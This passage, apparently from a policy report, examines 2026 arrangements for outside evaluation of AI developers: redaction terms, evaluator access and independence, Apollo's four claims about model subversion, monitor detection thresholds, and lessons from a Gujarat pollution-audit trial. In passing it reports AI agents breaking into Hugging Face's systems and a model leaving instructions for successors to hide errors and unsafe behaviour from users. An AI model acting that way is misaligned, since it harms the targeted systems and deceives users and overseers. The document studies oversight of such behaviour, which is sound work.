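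The most serious weakness METR acknowledged in the arrangement is that any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the disclosure of its information. If six companies joined, and two left after the evaluator found serious problems at them, the public report would describe four fairly sound companies, and every sentence in it could be true. There is no evidence that any company left the actual pilot, but a silent exit would not leave any evidence. Trial registries deal with this problem by listing trials before the results exist. METR could likewise name the participants at the start, though some companies might then decline to take part.

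Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, nothing important to those conclusions was missing. This helps readers, who most want to know whether anything important was removed. But METR decided for itself what was important, and it acknowledges that several details supporting its key claims were redacted without mention.

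METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

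Evaluators are usually right to leave out weak claims, but an evaluator worried about being invited back may apply a stricter test to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. A registered analysis would remove some of this discretion. If the plan requires the evaluator to list every deviation, it must report, for example, that the developer analysed 1,600 transcripts instead of the planned 2,000, and the developer would have little reason to see that disclosure as hostile.

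METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports handled redactions more openly. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with its assessment. It then judged the redactions by four published criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. It published its original review alongside an updated one written in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report. An appendix explained how the two reviews differed, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed while Anthropic was responding to it.

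### The White House accord and the October dispute

In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident increased pressure for outside scrutiny. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

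Late that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Independent evaluation was one of the accord's four safety measures, but Reuters reported that the text did not specify how anyone should conduct it. A company could satisfy that measure with almost any outside review, including one it could edit.

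Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The evaluators wanted independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

However, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

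Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it redacted confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

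The anonymous accounts and the companies' replies may both be largely true. Reuters saw an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential in the ordinary sense, so a company with this clause has little need for a separate right to approve the full text. How narrowly a contract defines confidential information therefore matters more than whether it promises editorial independence.

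METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how such terms work in practice. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Readers cannot easily detect changes of emphasis. A report with accurate findings and a softened summary would have the same fault as the sponsored drug trials whose conclusions did not match their results.

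### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced much stronger terms for one evaluator, METR. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six still do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (the models' internal design).

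METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these include customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details. METR may publicly describe and dispute the redactions, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

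METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the other two tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after that review.

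If Anthropic were the developer in the invented example that dropped 400 transcripts after seeing 52 flags, METR could publish that fact, because a count of transcripts is not customer data, legal advice or architecture. An evaluator in the lowest tier that found the same thing would need the company's permission to mention it.

The exception for architecture could still make evidence from inside the model hard to check. A probe reads activations, and the number of activations reveals something about the model's size and design. An evaluator that wanted to repeat the count of 52 might therefore need material that its agreement excludes. The company could let the evaluator run the frozen probe without seeing the activations, much as the secure hardware described earlier would.

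Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or remove its examiners. Still, the arrangement has begun to produce reports. By November, METR had published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report, probably this one, raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

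### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own scheme for embedded evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a different task.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the survey METR had wanted. In October METR had published proposals for assessing alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. The alignment proposal covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and how to check whether training may be suppressing evidence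 of worse misalignment. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internals of models, is closer to a contractor than an auditor. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and although it will also publish findings, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

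Transluce set out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, it accepts no payment and has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive an unredacted copy of the findings.

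One severe restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. If it found deception in such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. A developer could therefore keep such a finding private by not releasing the model, even while its staff continued to use it.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may disclose about it |
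|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Risks from AI agents used internally | Most capable internal models, their reasoning, private information | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | The nature of the redactions, and whether they were justified |
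| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Anything, since publication needs approval | No announced right |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods | Relevant code, data, training records, model snapshots and approved staff | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
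| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests | A handful of models, transcripts and safety documents | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Only METR's four-company pilot openly gave companies the right to leave silently. Transluce's published terms do not mention such a right. OpenAI would find it awkward to leave quietly anyway, because it has named its evaluators and their tasks, and journalists would notice if a report never appeared. But it can less conspicuously decline a request for more access, or let a six-week pilot end without agreeing to the follow-up planned for early 2027.

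### Promises, trade secrets and security

Critics welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but objected to the terms. Transluce, one of the evaluators, wrote that its access was not comparable to the "employee-level" access that Altman had appeared to promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the scheme a retreat from Altman's promise.

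Access to a developer's Slack messages matters more for enforcing an analysis plan than for studying a model. An evaluator can test a model for deception without knowing what its developers said to each other. But to show that the developers wrote an exclusion rule after seeing the count of 52, the evaluator may need the message in which someone first suggested the rule.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, noticed a more serious gap for a would-be custodian. OpenAI has invited outsiders to examine its models, tests and monitors, but none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

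OpenAI responded to the complaints about access by saying that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also pointed out that evaluators may ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

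The companies have good reasons for some of their caution. METR works with several competing developers, and its staff could carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. According to Reuters, negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

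Secrecy is a problem when a fact is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. For example, after OpenAI accidentally graded models' reasoning, it withheld the total amount of training. A sensible compromise is to let evaluators see more than they may publish, as Anthropic's agreement with METR largely does. OpenAI's terms restrict both what evaluators may see and what they may publish, so its evaluators may not know what information they are missing.

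Outside evaluators also have little time. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but stayed for six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, which is suing OpenAI, adds that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

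Registration would help with both difficulties. If a developer has registered a list of 2,000 transcripts, an evaluator who receives 1,600 can immediately tell that 400 are missing. Counting flags by a fixed rule also takes far less judgement than working out what happened in an incident.

### How close are Apollo's four claims to a registered analysis?

Apollo's agreement comes nearest to a registered analysis, because it sets out in advance what the assessors will examine. According to the summary that OpenAI published, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. "Subversion" means a model's attempt to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control them.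 Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations.

This prevents a developer from changing several things later. OpenAI can't respond to a bad result about internal use by saying that the project was really about training. Everyone also knows to expect four answers, so a report that covered only three would look incomplete.

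OpenAI's claims all state that there is no problem, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same four subjects as open questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion. This slight difference in wording matters if the evidence is thin, because a reader may assume that a claim stands until someone refutes it but will see that an unanswered question is still open.

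None of the claims has a published threshold. The table gives invented rules that could supply one.

| Claim | What is still open | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Which training runs, and what counts as an incentive | The claim fails if, in the listed runs, subversive answers earned higher average rewards than honest answers to the same tasks |
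| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | What makes an evaluation strong | The claim fails if more than 1 run in 1,000 shows subversion. The test counts only if it also catches 80% of attempts by a model trained to subvert |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Which sessions, and what counts as an attempt | The claim fails if two reviewers, working separately, identify the same attempt in a random sample of 10,000 sessions |
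| The reasoning would be detectable | By which monitor, and how often | The claim fails if the monitor misses more than 10% of planted examples at a 1% false-alarm rate |

A single attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, but even with no threshold to dispute, people would still argue over whether an incident was an attempt, a misunderstanding or ordinary work done clumsily. This is the relabelling problem again, so the plan should define an attempt and name who will apply the definition.

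Finding no attempts would also prove less than the claim's wording suggests. Suppose Apollo reads a random sample of 10,000 sessions and finds none. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.03%. If OpenAI's staff ran a million sessions in that period, as many as 300 could have contained an attempt. If reviewers recognise only half of the attempts they read, the limit rises to 600. The calculation also requires a random sample from the whole period, but the agreement confines Apollo to specified models and periods.

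The choice of models could decide the result. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If the agreed training runs include that one, there is already evidence against the claim about training. If they don't, Apollo could truthfully report finding no problems, but that result would not apply to the GPT-5.6 Sol run. The plan should therefore list both the included and excluded models, with a reason for each.

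The clause on redaction is an improvement. It lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The clause is weak because it depends on motive, and an unfavourable number often reveals something confidential as well. If Apollo wanted to publish that a monitor had missed 24 of 60 planted attempts, OpenAI could argue in good faith that the figure would help attackers. Apollo could still publish its conclusion that the monitor was inadequate, but readers would have to take it on trust. If OpenAI agreed in advance never to redact certain numbers, such as sample sizes, exclusions and counts of failures, that would avoid an argument about motive.

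A separate rule covers what Apollo learns in discussions with OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and mistakes, but it also makes abandoned analyses harder to expose, since they may have left no record in the files Apollo can see. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team tried five probes and kept the cleanest. If Apollo couldn't find the other four and OpenAI wouldn't attest to them, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

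Apollo could easily add the missing thresholds. It could write its decision rules before opening the data, give OpenAI a chance to object, and then publish the rules or leave them sealed with a custodian. It could also keep the test scenarios secret from OpenAI. The assessment has two stages, so Apollo could register the rules for evaluations, internal use and detectability after finishing its work on training, when it will know the company's systems better. The rules would also bind Apollo, which matters because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has reasons to interpret a borderline result in the developer's favor.

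The plan would also need to cover cases where the evaluator cannot reach an answer, which is already a realistic prospect. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to researchers at Nightingale, the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. If such a refusal makes a claim impossible to test, the plan should require the claim to be recorded as unsupported. Otherwise the company would be better off withholding evidence against itself than producing it.

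Even if a claim clearly failed, the published terms would not require OpenAI to act, whether by delaying a release, restricting internal use of the model or running a second test. OpenAI would face an unfavourable public report, but it could respond by disputing the interpretation. It could commit now to a modest response, such as suspending the affected model's access to sensitive internal systems until the model passed a new registered test. Apollo could then report whether OpenAI had kept that commitment, which is easier to judge than whether a model is subversive.

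## Do auditors stay independent of the companies they audit?

An evaluator with deep access and the right to publish may still go easy on a developer that pays it or decides whether to invite it back. The AI agreements of 2026 are too new to show how often this happens. The evidence from pollution control is much better, because economists have tested the effect of auditors' incentives by randomized experiment.

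### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and send the readings to the state regulator. The system has safeguards on paper. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

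*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

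Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009 and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
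3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants under the usual system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne dust, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

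In the invented example, the developer's 28 flags against a limit of 35 would fall in the same band. One such result proves nothing, but a long run of them would be suspicious.

The new system reduced the excess of passing readings from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

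About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the proportion of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. The estimate also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

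The trial made all the changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Higher pay without back-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes.

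Two comparisons give weaker evidence about the individual parts, because the researchers did not randomise either one. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants that still chose and paid them, which suggests that inspection helps even when the client pays the auditor.

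### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundled debts and found that its internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business. Differences between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but both are consistent with what happened in Gujarat.

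Proposals for auditing AI are usually modeled on financial auditing. Until 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting services, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

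Under the reform, companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, argued for mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Eleven years later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Comparing audits before and after 2002 is a hard way to measure the overseer's effect, because Congress changed several rules at once and companies and investors had just become much more alert to fraud. Gujarat already had compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, and neither stopped the false reports. An overseer probably has to repeat some of the auditors' work to be useful.

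### Who pays the AI evaluators?

Anthropic's agreement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is the AI arrangement most like the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and will pay it directly. Faculty will test Anthropic's models for misalignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

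In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to sell services built around Claude. Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to receive training on the model. An unfavourable report from Faculty could therefore hurt another part of Accenture, even if Faculty's own fee were guaranteed.

According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the evaluators' public letter also said that, at a minimum, evaluators should not belong to or answer to the leading AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Its fee may satisfy the third, because a flat fee doesn't depend on the findings, but the prospect of renewing such a large contract creates a similar incentive.

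Anthropic has acknowledged that the arrangement isn't ideal, telling AFP that it was funding Accenture directly because the work was urgent and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other AI developers, and Anthropic with other evaluators. This should make Faculty somewhat less dependent on one client, though it doesn't affect the joint business group.

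The nonprofit evaluators have kept more distance from AI developers. Transluce accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI, and METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR's recent assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research was unpaid, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. However, an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that developers had given it non-public access and free computing credits for research.

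Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. It is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training, so it has a reason to report that the fixes worked. It is also venture-backed, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Both Goodfire and Apollo should state in their reports whether OpenAI pays them and how much.

All of these evaluators need the developer's consent to work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that this makes experts worry about their independence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the practice is about to spread, since the signatories of the White House accord agreed on 3 December to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month. Six companies will therefore be looking for auditors at the same time, and each can look for a lenient one.

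### Can an unpaid evaluator be biased?

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs access to their models, and only the developers can provide it. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control without deeper access. Losing access to one of the few leading developers would seriously harm an organisation that exists to study their models. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with developers influenced some of its choices in the four-company pilot.

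Friendships and shared careers can also affect an auditor's independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. They have not shown that the ties changed any finding, but the ties would be a reasonable concern even if everyone involved were honest. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. On this view, the bias is unconscious, so being sincere doesn't prevent it.

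The Gujarat trial is only partly reassuring. Auditors reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so their earlier bias could be reduced. But they visited a plant for about a day, three times a year, whereas METR's six embedded staff have offices at Anthropic and work alongside its employees for much longer. This close contact helps them notice things a visitor would miss, but it probably also makes them more sympathetic to the employees' explanations.

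An evaluator with no ties to the industry might not be better, because much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside a few companies. Ties can also help an evaluator if former colleagues trust it enough to tell it about a problem. Doing so may have become riskier at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers the company dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it dismissed the researchers for violating its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

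*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay about organisations such as METR and Apollo, argues more broadly that the safety community's flagship project has ended up helping AI companies. A developer can benefit from an evaluator's reputation even without paying the evaluator. Even if the evaluator could examine only a small part of the company's work, the public may remember only that the evaluator was involved.

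A registered decision rule leaves an evaluator little room to favor the developer, but the evaluator has much more discretion in judging whether there was a good reason to drop 400 transcripts. Someone with no continuing relationship with the developer should make that judgment, or at least review it.

### Proposals for auditing the auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the most detailed set of remedies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice and would be the baseline for advanced AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires the auditor to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and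 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

In the invented example, a level 1 auditor might receive the 1,600 remaining transcripts and correctly confirm that they contained 28 flags. A level 2 auditor would be more likely to see the company's own records of the run and notice that 400 transcripts were missing. Both could publish honest reports, so a reader would need to know the auditor's level to judge how far to rely on each one.

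Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would stop evaluators from negotiating for jobs at the company whose model they are assessing, but would also keep scarce experts away from useful work for a while.

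Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to introduce, but it leaves the conflict of interest in place. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew that plants paid their auditors, and all agreed that the resulting reports were unreliable. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

A pooled fund could pay for the audits. If six developers each needed two assessments a year, at $5 million per assessment, the total would be $60 million a year. The developers could easily afford this, since Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture. It would be harder to make them pay a compulsory levy into a fund they didn't control, so that none could stop paying after a bad report.

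Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Separately, they recommend public assessments of audit quality, funded by companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work from wider auditing. Not every contributor endorses every proposal. The recommendations are not entirely self-serving, since an overseer could also put a poor evaluator out of business.

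These proposals could be combined with the changes tested in Gujarat:

| Change in Gujarat | AI evaluation in late 2026 | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers choose their evaluators | An independent body draws from an accredited list |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Anthropic pays Faculty, while METR and Transluce decline payment | A compulsory levy on developers pays fixed fees |
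| Back-checks on 20% of readings | No general system | A second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the registered analyses |
| Pay for accuracy | No general system | A bonus for correct counts and for finding planted faults |

The last row is the hardest to transfer to AI. A college could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare its reading with the auditor's, but nobody has an equally reliable measurement of whether a model is misaligned. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of a test. An overseer should therefore pay evaluators for accuracy only on work with a checkable answer, such as counting flags or detecting lies by a reference model that researchers trained to lie. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with one another's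 general judgements would discourage them from reporting an unusual but correct concern.

### The industry's own standards body

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected most of the body's funding to come from the industry. The AI company Cohere criticised the idea as a cartel.

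The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not explained what enforcement powers it would have.

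They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December it still appears to be a plan, although one news aggregator reported in October that the companies had already formed it.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is also a private body, but most brokers that deal with the public must join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and supervises it. Without mandatory membership and government supervision, a developer could leave the AI body over a decision it disliked, and nobody outside the industry could correct a weak standard.

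Control over certification is the most worrying part of the plan. If developers govern the body that certifies auditors, they can together exclude a strict auditor even if no single developer could. Brundage and colleagues' proposal reduces this danger by giving the government the final decision on standards.

The plan may also run into competition law. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption that would let the leading companies coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He fears the companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. A common standard for registering analyses could still be useful if an independent body chose and paid the people who checked compliance.

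### Are there enough evaluators for random assignment?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, but only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and they specialise. Assigning them at random would protect their independence, but it could send biosecurity experts to look for deception in a model's activations, which is outside their field.

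Random assignment works even when few evaluators are qualified. Suppose that four evaluators are qualified to check a deception probe and six developers need one checked. If the developers choose, a lenient evaluator could win all six contracts. If an independent body draws names instead, each evaluator would average one and a half, so a reputation for leniency would bring no extra contracts. For specialised work, the body could draw only from evaluators with the right skills. Where only one is qualified, the pool could still pay that evaluator's fee and have a second organisation check its calculations.

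Developers' worries about secrecy could make the shortage worse. If developers barred an evaluation organisation from working at two of them at once, four organisations could serve only four of the six developers. Applying the rule to individual staff instead would let one organisation serve several developers. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, so teams of that size at six developers would need 36 people. That is a lot for the existing nonprofits, but not for an industry that plans to spend billions of dollars on evaluation.

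Developers would also need a way to object to an evaluator with a real conflict of interest, such as a large investment from a competitor. They should have to state the objection before the draw and let the independent body rule on it. If each developer could reject one evaluator without giving a reason, all six might reject the strictest one, leaving it with no work.

The supply of evaluators can grow. In both years of the Gujarat trial, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the work paid better than usual. New AI evaluators would take longer to train, and good pay can't quickly give them years of experience with advanced models. But registration lets evaluators divide the work. A competent statistician could compare a report with its plan, leaving the few misalignment experts free to judge the reasons for any deviation.

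## Could government AI institutes be the custodian?

Private evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. A government institute doesn't need developers' money, and a law could entitle it to access. How well an institute could serve as custodian therefore depends largely on its legal powers, which differ greatly among the three most important institutes as of late 2026.

### What the institutes may do

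Rishi Sunak's government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Parliament has given it no powers of its own, so it can't demand documents or fine anyone. It gets models through voluntary agreements with the leading developers (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

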